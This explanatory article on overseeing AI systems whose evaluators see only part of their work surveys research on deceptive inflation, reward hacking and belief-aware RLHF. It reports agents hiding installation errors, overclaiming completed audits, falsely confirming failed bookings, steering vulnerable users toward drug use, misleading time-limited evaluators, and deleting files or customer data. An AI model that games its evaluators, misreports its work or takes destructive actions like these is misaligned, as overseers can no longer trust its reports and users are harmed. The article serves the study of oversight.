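# Supervising AI systems when feedback is late or incomplete

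## What does it mean for feedback to be late or incomplete?

Modern AI systems learn much of their behaviour from feedback, meaning judgements of what they did. During training, the system attempts a task, a person or another AI model rates the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rated behaviour more common. Feedback also matters after release, when a customer or an employer has to notice bad work and get it corrected. Judging is easiest when the judge can see everything at once, as is roughly the case when someone reads a chatbot's answer to a simple question. Someone using an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a job over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can rarely do this, because most of the steps happen out of sight and some of their consequences take weeks to appear.

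The *supervisor* is the person or organisation responsible for noticing and correcting what the system does, while the *evaluator* is the person or model whose ratings train or judge the system. If a company pays contractors to rate its model's answers, the company is the supervisor and the contractors are the evaluators.

### An installation and its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately small example in which an agent has to install a graphics driver and CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards, on a user's computer. The user sees only a log of the commands' output. If the CUDA installation fails, as it sometimes does, an error message normally appears in the log, but the agent can add a few characters to its command that make the computer discard error messages.

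The terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, fit this case directly. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions: in a given situation, how likely it is to attempt the installation, skip it, or attempt it with error messages switched off. Training adjusts the policy. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations, actions and effects in one run of the task. Each situation s carries a *reward* R(s), a number for how good it is, and the *return* of a trajectory adds these up:

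G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

For most jobs nobody can write down R, so developers infer it from people's opinions, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate the system's outputs, and training steers the policy towards what they seem to prefer. In the standard mathematical model of a comparison, the evaluator chooses trajectory A over trajectory B with probability σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how sensitive the evaluator is to differences in return. The evaluator chooses at random when the returns are equal, and almost always picks the trajectory with the higher return when the difference is large.

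The formula assumes an evaluator who knows both returns, but someone reading a log has to guess them. The *true return* is how good the trajectory was by the supervisor's own standard, and the *observed return* is how good it seems to an evaluator who saw only part of it. Suppose a failed CUDA installation has a return of −3 if the error is visible and −4 if it is hidden, because the user will lose time finding out. A log that never mentions CUDA could also mean that the agent skipped the step, which has a return of 0. If the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent skipped the step and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, the silent log has an observed return of −0.8. With β = 1, the user prefers the run with the hidden error to the one with the visible error about 90% of the time, whereas a user who saw everything would prefer it about 27% of the time.

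The user's position is called *partial observability*, meaning that the evaluator can't see some of the facts that bear on how good the work was. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback must produce policies that inflate their apparent performance, waste effort on making a good impression, or both.

### Faulty rewards and their exploitation

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the behaviour that earns reward in training and the behaviour the supervisor wants. *Reward hacking* is earning high reward through behaviour that a supervisor who understood it would reject. A reward can be misspecified for a long time before any policy exploits the flaw.

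*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a classic example, a robot that cleans offices. Under ordinary conditions, the robot's success might be proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, so a designer might base the reward on bleach. While the robot cleans normally, the reward rises with its success, and the data contain no sign of a problem. The reward is still flawed, but the flaw becomes visible only if the robot starts pouring bleach down the drain and someone checks the drain.

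Reward hacking is also hard to notice because the policy has learned to raise the same number a supervisor would check to see whether training is going well. If the robot earns reward for an office with no visible mess, it gets the same score for covering a mess as for removing it. In the installation example, an evaluator who approves of logs without errors has a sensible standard until the policy finds the command that suppresses errors, which raises the approval rate without fixing them.

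### Four gaps in what an evaluator knows

An evaluator may not see some of an AI system's actions, may be unable to measure the outcome, may learn the outcome late, or may know a fact only because the system reported it. All four problems can occur in one job, but they call for different remedies. There are examples of each in the work AI agents do in 2026.

Unseen actions are the most familiar form of incomplete feedback. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, mention agents that silently edit or delete files, and note that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Speed alone can keep a person from seeing an action. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is more than 400 files a second,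 too fast for a person to follow even if the screen had listed every deletion.

Other outcomes are visible but still go unmeasured. SWE-bench Verified is a test of coding ability in which an automatic grader runs a project's tests on the AI's proposed change. The research organisation METR had maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, review changes that had passed. They would have rejected roughly half, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) also reports a check for the opposite error, which found a valid change that the grader had rejected in only one of 27 issues. The grader therefore erred mostly by being too lenient, and a policy trained on its verdicts would exploit that leniency.

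In that case a better measurement existed, but it took some experts' time. For research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), there may be no expert who can provide one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do this research under pressure to satisfy reviewers, the mistakes that remain will be concentrated among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument, not a measurement, but the mechanism is simple, since review removes the errors that reviewers can find.

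Late outcomes are routine in software, where a change can pass every test and cause a failure months later. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares agents and human programmers on such late failures. It searches a project's history for repairs, using words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix" in the descriptions of changes, and traces each repair back to the earlier change that made it necessary. Any such count is provisional because it omits faults that nobody has repaired yet. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) instead checks whether each flaw that an AI-written change introduced is still present in the project's latest version. *Delay* is the time, or the number of further actions, between an action and the report of its outcome. It consists of the time the consequence takes to happen and the time until somebody notices it.

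The remaining gap concerns facts that the evaluator learns only from a *self-report*, the system's own account of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service's code. A client who commissions such an audit receives a list of problems and a description of what the agent examined. If the list is short, the client has only that description to help them judge whether the code is clean or the agent stopped reading early. Smyth and colleagues compared these descriptions with the agents' recorded actions and found that some agents claimed complete reviews when they had never opened some of the files. *Overclaiming* means reporting work that the system's own record shows it did not do.

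Some of the theory also excludes self-reports. Lang and colleagues describe an AI system that manages a person's savings and tells them the value is rising when it is falling. They set this case aside by assuming that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, not directly on the agent's actions. Their agent can tamper with a log by changing what happens on the computer, but it cannot send the evaluator a false report directly.

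### Delay and permanent invisibility

Late feedback can still be used to train an agent. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to predict real events, with the number of questions set to 500 a day. The outcomes are unknown when the agent answers, so the reward comes only after the events are decided. Feedback may also carry very little information. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed parameters receives a single bit after each task, recording whether the final state of a database was correct, and a memory system carries lessons over to later tasks. Real-world equivalents of that bit include a customer confirming that a problem is solved or a human reviewer signing off.

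Waiting does not help if the outcome never becomes visible. A user who reads only logs will not learn of a suppressed error even after a thousand installations, unless something outside the log reveals the failure, such as a program that fails to start. For any hidden outcome, it therefore matters whether it will eventually surface and whether anyone will then be able to connect it with the action that caused it.

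Connecting an outcome to the action that caused it is difficult when many actions lie in between. If a shop runs short of cash in March, any of a hundred decisions since January may be the cause. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) handles this with simulated small businesses, which, unlike real ones, can be run more than once from the same point. The researchers replay a business up to a chosen morning between day 60 and day 85, restoring its exact state, then run four different continuations with the same random events, so any later differences come from the agent's choices.

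Late feedback also lets errors accumulate. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and outcomes are reported after 30 days, it will have made about 6,000 further changes by the time the first report arrives, all under a policy that may contain the fault. Training can then correct the policy, but the 6,000 changes remain until somebody goes back over them. Some losses are complete before any feedback could arrive. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports a complaint by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, that an AI agent wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports a similar loss of a finished television season. Feedback about such a loss may make the next agent more careful, but recovering the data requires a backup.

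### What finished work leaves out

Different trajectories can end in the same product. An evaluator who sees only the product must rate them all the same, including those in which the agent skipped a safety check or made up a figure that happened to be right. Training on such ratings cannot favour a careful trajectory over a careless one that ends in the same product, and it will favour careless trajectories if they reach an acceptable product more often.

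Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to find out how often this matters. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Its score depends mainly on whether the task ends in the correct state, so an agent that bypasses an authorisation step or tells the customer about a policy that does not exist can score as well as one that follows the rules. Cao and colleagues used a model to check the full transcripts of three 2025 models against the rules the agents were supposed to follow. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks on all four attempts by the ordinary score, but no model exceeded 24% when only runs without violations counted.

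The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5, one of the three models under test, was also the judge. Cao and colleagues also checked 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark, including tasks whose definitions left out legitimate solutions. Even the low end of the range would mean that a business should have rejected more than a quarter of the apparent successes.

The obvious remedy is to read the transcript along with the product, but reviewers' attention is limited. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get many permission requests stop looking closely at what they approve. They also cite evidence that experienced developers trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. If developers of AI systems then treat quick approvals as signs of good work, training may favour confident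 summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review even shallower. This loop could arise without anyone intending it, though Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and do not measure it.

### Scalable oversight and informed oversight

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of getting safe behaviour out of a system when the supervisor can apply the real standard only occasionally. Their example was a cleaning robot, ideally judged by how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is dirt on the floor.

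"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying the problem through a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of cases but is evaluated on its performance in all of them. The paper is fairly hopeful about this approach. A rare but reliable check, which would now be called an *audit*, might give an agent a reason to be open, because when it hides a mess, the user's approval no longer predicts the reward that eventually counts. This depends on the check being right whenever someone runs it.

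Paul Christiano used the name *informed oversight* for the problem of how an overseer can reward an agent properly when the agent knows something relevant that the overseer does not. Taylor (2016) included it in a list of eight research problems, framing it as how to train a system to act in ways that help its overseer assess it accurately. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives two examples to show that a more intelligent overseer can still face this problem. In the first, an agent solves a Sudoku but hands in only part of the solution. The overseer may be better at Sudoku and still be unable to tell whether those digits belong to any complete solution. In the second, the agent has to produce pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them. If the overseer cannot detect such messages, it must give the same reward whether or not a picture contains one. A discussion on the same page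 notes that the Sudoku solver can prove its honesty by showing the rest of the grid, but there is no short proof that a picture contains nothing hidden.

An overseer could refuse to reward any action it does not understand. Christiano objected that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and this overseer would lose all the benefit of them. The overseer could instead reward actions because similar ones seem to have turned out well, but this brings back the original difficulty that an outcome can seem good when it isn't. For example, an agent that guards a computer network and is rewarded whenever the monitor shows no attack earns as much by hiding attacks from the monitor as by keeping attackers out.

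## What does training teach a system when its evaluator sees only part of its work?

A system benefits from hiding attacks from a monitor only if its evaluators don't account for hidden attacks. Evaluators know that logs and monitors miss things, and they may discount what they see accordingly. Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out which behavior training rewards when evaluators do this imperfectly.

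### From a partial view to a reward

In the model, the agent sees its whole situation, but the evaluator may see only part of it. An *observation function* O maps each situation to what the evaluator sees. Different situations can produce the same observation, as when a skipped step and a hidden failure look the same in the installation log. For a trajectory τ, O(τ) is the full sequence of observations, such as a finished log.

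The evaluator then has to guess what happened. B(τ′ | o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to trajectory τ′ after seeing the observations o. This *belief* may come from careful reasoning or from habit, and the main theorem doesn't require it to be accurate. The evaluator does know how good each possible trajectory would be, so the observed return is an average of true returns, weighted by belief:

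G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′)

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′. When the evaluator compares two runs, the choice follows the usual formula, with observed returns in place of true ones.

The training algorithm interprets comparisons as if the evaluator saw everything. If evaluators prefer trajectory A to trajectory B 73% of the time and β = 1, the algorithm infers that A's return is higher by 1. With enough comparisons, it can infer a return for every trajectory, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. These returns are the values of G_obs. The algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest average observed return, J_obs(π), although the supervisor wants the one with the highest average true return, J(π).

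This derivation assumes unlimited comparison data and *deterministic* observations, meaning that the same situation always looks the same to the evaluator. If observations vary at random, the choice frequencies blend reactions to different logs, and the algorithm can no longer recover G_obs from them. Lang and colleagues argue that the result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

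### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a trajectory's return. The *overestimation error* E⁺ is the amount by which the observed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is the amount by which the observed return falls short of the true return, or zero if it does not. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the trajectories that a policy π produces.

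Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest true return. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and observed return are both higher than the best policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and true return are both lower. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without a plan to deceive.

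Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because correcting an evaluator's low opinion sounds like a good thing. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but the student gets no advice.

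The theorem concerns a policy π_obs that has the highest possible observed return but not the highest true return, and a policy π* that has the highest possible true return but not the highest observed return. If observations are deterministic, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For any trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the observed return minus the true return, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. The same holds for averages:

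Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy π_obs has a higher observed return than π* but a lower true return, so its observed return minus its true return is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so π_obs must have more overestimation than π*, less underestimation, or both. If it has more overestimation, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since its observed return is also higher. If it has less underestimation, it meets the definition of overjustification, since its true return is also lower.

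The theorem doesn't give the size of the damage, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate it as a bound on the damage in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They call J_obs(π) − J(π) the evaluation error of a policy and show that the error of π_obs must exceed that of π* by at least the true return that π_obs loses relative to π*. For example, a policy whose true return is 2 points below that of π* can score highest only if its evaluation error is at least 2 points greater than that of π*.

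An evaluator can overrate a system even when training has worked. Lang and colleagues construct small cases in which training selects the truly best policy although the evaluator overrates it, and others in which training selects an inferior policy that the evaluator underrates. A supervisor who finds that evaluators overrate a system therefore still has to ask whether a better policy was available.

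### How suspicious does the user have to be?

The paper's appendix gives the installation example higher stakes than the −3 and −4 of the simplified version. Installing the graphics driver adds 1 to the return, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r. The return is therefore 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the agent stops after the driver, −4 if CUDA fails visibly and −4 − r if the agent hides the failure.

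Let p_H be the user's suspicion, the probability they assign to a hidden failure when the log confirms the driver and contains nothing else. The observed return of this silent log is

(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so suppression changes the log only after a failure. It pays whenever the silent log looks better than a visible failure, that is, when 1 − p_H(5 + r) is greater than −4. This gives a threshold of

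p_H = 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A user who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still rewards the concealment. The remaining 20% chance that the agent merely stopped keeps the observed return at −3.8, above the −4 of an honest failure. The threshold falls as concealment harms the user more. If r = 5, a suspicion above 50% is enough to remove the agent's incentive to hide errors.

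The table shows the average returns when CUDA has a 50% chance of installing correctly and r = 1.

| After installing the driver, the agent… | True return | Observed return at 50% suspicion | Observed return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training selects the policy that hides errors. The user overestimates it by 1.5 on average and doesn't overestimate the honest policy at all, so this is deceptive inflation. At 90% suspicion, training selects the honest policy, which is also the best one.

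Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in simulations. They generated an artificial user's choices for all 28 pairs of distinct trajectories, fitted a reward to those choices as ordinary RLHF would, and computed the best policy for that reward. They kept the chance of success at 50% and varied the user's suspicion and the penalty r. The policy switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the threshold the formula predicts. Because the artificial user follows the model's assumptions, this result confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how suspicious real users are.

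A suspicious evaluator can also train an agent to choose a worse action to show that it isn't hiding anything, a problem called overjustification. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1, because an attempt with visible errors averages −2.5. But a user with 90% suspicion reads the log from stopping as a probable cover-up and values it at −4.4. Training therefore selects the visible attempt, even though it fails nine times out of ten.

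Making the user more or less suspicious does not fix this case. An agent that stops will always leave the ambiguous log. An agent that tries CUDA with errors hidden leaves that log only when the attempt fails, and gets credit for a visible success the rest of the time, so it always looks better to the user. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF cannot find the best policy when the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

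### Paying to be seen

The other example involves installing Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. With default settings, the log records the NumPy installation only if it fails. A verbose setting prints a long confirmation of success that the user would rather not read. If stopping after Python is worth 0, a quiet success is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, and a success with verbose output is worth 5 − r.

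If the chance of success is 50% and r = 1, installing quietly is worth 2 on average, installing with verbose output is worth 1.5, and skipping NumPy is worth 0. Training never selects the quiet installation here, because the user can't tell a quiet success from a skipped step. Skipping the step always produces a silent log, while installing quietly produces an error message half the time.

Which of the other two policies earns more depends on the user's trust, meaning the probability they assign to a quiet success when the log shows no result. The trust threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the chance of success, and it equals 30% with these numbers. Above the threshold, the agent earns more by skipping NumPy and letting the user assume it was installed, while below it the agent earns more by installing NumPy and printing the confirmation. The simulations matched the formula except at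 four settings, where the agent used verbose output although the formula predicted it would skip NumPy.

The example also shows that the definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests. At 90% trust, Lang and colleagues classify the agent that skips NumPy as showing both failures. It inflates the user's estimate by 4.5, and it also counts as overjustifying because it removes the small underestimation that a quiet success would have suffered and has a lower true return. The agent meets this definition without having done the work, so when the theorem guarantees "at least one of" the two failures, overjustification does not necessarily mean that a well-meaning agent went too far to show its work.

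### What if the evaluator knows the agent's habits?

In all these examples, the user's belief stays the same whatever the agent does. If the user instead knew that the agent always hides errors, they would recognise every silent log as a hidden failure. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, their ratings would be 11 half the time and −5 half the time, averaging 3, which is the policy's true return. More generally, Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for every policy if the evaluator knows the policy and the environment precisely and reasons according to the laws of probability. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback on average without looking at any logs.

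Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training changes the policy repeatedly, so evaluators would have to learn the agent's new behavior after each update, and the behavior they most need to know about doesn't appear in the log. Lang and colleagues and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) both explore a more modest proposal, which is to leave the evaluator's belief as it is and have the training algorithm correct for it.

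The model's formula simplifies how real people choose, but Lang and colleagues give an example in which no fixed way of choosing would lead the agent to its best option. The agent has three options, and the evaluator can't distinguish the results of the second and third. The third is the best, but it occasionally produces the result of the first. If the evaluator favours the appearance shared by the second and third, the agent does best by picking the second, which always has that appearance. If the evaluator favours the appearance of the first, the agent picks the first.

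The assumption that the agent doesn't write the evaluator's observations is a more serious restriction for chatbots and agents, whose users often know only what the system tells them. The proof's algebra could probably handle messages by treating them as part of the situation. The evaluator's belief is harder to handle because it would then have to include how far they trust what the agent says, and the model doesn't explain how that trust forms or how training might exploit it. The best early evidence on this comes from an experiment.

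### A booking assistant that lies about failed bookings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards conversations that users had rated especially highly and away from those they had rated especially poorly.

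In one of the four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees only the chatbot's messages. Users tended to give the chatbot poor ratings when it mentioned the error, and it learned to stop mentioning it. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it questioned the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

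The false confirmation is a simple case of deceptive inflation, because the user rates the conversation highly in the belief that a nonexistent booking is real. The high rating also depends on the user giving it before trying to travel. *RLHS* (2025) tries to remedy this weakness by simulating hindsight.

Williams and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. That is arguably worse for a supervisor, because a traveller will eventually discover a missing ticket, but one who was talked out of booking may never learn that the tool failed. Mixing in ordinary safety data was not very effective either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

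Partial observability affects every user of the booking assistant equally. Williams and colleagues also studied a weakness that only some users have, using a chatbot that acts as a therapist. They made 2% of its users gullible or overdependent, and these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. An evaluator who sampled conversations at random would seldom see the problem, even if they could read each conversation in full.

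The study's main limitation is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose how those users would respond, and describe one of their four settings, in which users enjoy the harmful action they were unsure about, as unrealistic. The experiments show that a model trained with a simple method learns such exploits within a few rounds when the ratings reward them, but they don't measure how often real ratings do.

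### Human evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators who could in principle check everything but had too little time to do so. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters was given a passage, typically about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long. It chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a programming problem, and they could run the program on their own tests.

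The researchers trained the question-answering model against two different rewards, one learned from ratings of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in a set that averaged 34. In all three cases, the evaluators approved of the trained model's work more often, but its correctness hardly changed.

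| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong work they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Reduced effort does not explain this, because those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and in cases that Wen and colleagues examined, they passed every test the evaluators wrote.

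For a time, this study was the standard evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in its question-answering half (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model, which stood in for evaluators during training, was never given the passage, so it couldn't tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The code also cut the passages to a few hundred tokens before the trained model read them. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the reruns, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

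Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general-preference reward, using a newer model, adding step-by-step reasoning and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. In a control run with the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. This complicates their explanation that the missing text alone caused the hacking, since changing the model or adding reasoning was apparently enough to remove it.

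The original researchers defended their design in a reply that accompanies another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies shorten texts in training to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check long sources.

The reply is partly convincing as a description of hurried evaluators, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators did have the passage, and the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions. The question-answering result is also a poor test of Lang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only part. In this experiment, neither the trained model nor the reward model had the full text, so the trained model had little true return to sacrifice and could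 learn almost nothing except how to sound convincing. In the corrected run, both models had the full text, and giving the right answer was a good way to earn reward.

The programming result is less in doubt. The code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions there too, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, and they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators for either task. They do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems.

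*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support using a different measure, the number of statements a model made with little regard for truth before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language the paper tracked became more frequent in its main benchmark. These counts don't measure how many readers the model would have misled.

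### Adding a monitor that sees the whole run

When an evaluator can't see all of a system's work, an obvious response is to add one that can. Li and colleagues trained agents alongside a monitor, a second model that reads the full trajectory and tries to point out deception. A third model checks the monitor's accusations against the record. Training rewards the monitor for exposing real deception, penalizes it for false accusations and missed deception, and penalizes the agent for each confirmed accusation. Because the monitor keeps learning, the agent can't settle on a trick that a fixed monitor would overlook.

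Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect checker, the agent has no reason to deceive if the expected penalty exceeds the policy's advantage in evaluation error. In the installation example with 50% suspicion, that advantage is 1.5, so an average penalty above 1.5 per run would be enough. The guarantee can still hold if the checker makes some mistakes, as long as they are too small to make a false accusation look better than a true one and the penalty remains large enough.

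In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative did. It also improved the rate of tasks completed without deception by 15.3% in web search and 39.8% in online shopping over the best alternatives. The gains persisted when the monitor was noticeably less capable than the agent.

The method depends on a complete record of the run. It suits the booking assistant, where the record includes the failed tool call that the user never sees, and evaluators who don't have time to read everything. It can't help with a fact that no log contains, such as whether a change to a program will cause a failure next month.

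## Can the true goal be recovered from incomplete feedback?

Even without a complete record of a run, a supervisor has the evaluators' ratings and may know something about how the evaluators reach them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball. Ordinary RLHF attributes that approval to what the hand did, so it rewards hovering. An algorithm with information about the evaluators' beliefs could attribute the approval to grasping, and then even a mistaken rating would provide correct information about what people want.

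Lang and colleagues worked out the limits of this remedy. Even if the algorithm has unlimited comparisons and knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation, several different goals may fit the ratings.

### Different goals, same ratings

Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow website. Repairing the database is worth 6 to the owner. Switching off the site's security checks also makes the pages load faster, but is worth only 2. The owner sees the same fast pages either way and considers the two explanations equally likely, so they value what they see at 4. The agent could also call in a specialist, which the owner would see and correctly value at 7.

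The algorithm can infer from the ratings that the two hidden outcomes average 4. But 10 and −2 also average 4, and an owner with those values would give the same ratings. If the algorithm assigns 10 to the repair, the agent will repair the database instead of calling the specialist, which leaves the owner worse off by 1. The algorithm could equally assign −2 to the repair and 10 to switching off the checks, in which case the agent would switch them off and leave the owner worse off by 5. Since 1,000 and −992 average 4 as well, the ratings don't limit how valuable a hidden outcome might appear. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because every further rating of a fast page will also be 4.

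Lang and colleagues use *ambiguity* to mean the set of all changes to the return that no rating would reveal. Adding 4 to the repair and subtracting 4 from switching off the checks is one such change. A change must meet two conditions to be in the set. First, for every observation, it must average zero across the trajectories the evaluator considers possible, weighted by how likely the evaluator believes each one is. Second, some change to the rewards for individual situations must produce it, because a return is a sum of those rewards.

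Their theorem says that a return function G̃ fits the ratings exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here G is the true return and c is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. B is a table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. Its *kernel*, ker B, contains the changes to G that average to zero in every row. Γ turns rewards into returns, and its *image*, im Γ, contains every return that some set of rewards can produce. The ambiguity is the overlap between the kernel and the image. If the overlap contains only zero, the ratings determine G up to the constant, as they do when the evaluator sees everything.

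The condition about rewards can remove the ambiguity completely. Suppose the agent also switches off security checks in another job, where the owner can see it, and the ratings there show that doing so has a reward of 2. If it has the same reward in the website job, the repair must have a reward of 6, because the two average 4.

In Lang and colleagues' software-installation example with NumPy, the ratings contain enough information to determine the return. In their CUDA example they don't, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The ratings determine only a weighted average of the values of the two kinds of success, so a reward function can fit them perfectly while putting an enormous value on succeeding with errors suppressed. An agent trained on that function would hide errors, even though the algorithm modeled the user's beliefs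 exactly.

### A test in four settings

Lang and colleagues tried belief-aware training in four settings of these examples where ordinary RLHF produces an inferior policy. They again used an artificial user, but this time the reward model accounted for the user's beliefs.

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware training | Did belief-aware training find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | hides errors | hides errors | No |
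| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | attempts the installation with errors visible | stops after the driver | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | skips NumPy | installs quietly | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | installs with a long confirmation | installs quietly | Yes |

Three successes out of four slightly overstates the result. The theory explains only the two NumPy successes. It predicts leftover ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. Knowing the evaluator's beliefs also doesn't guarantee an improvement over ordinary RLHF. In one example in the appendix, some of the returns that fit the ratings lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

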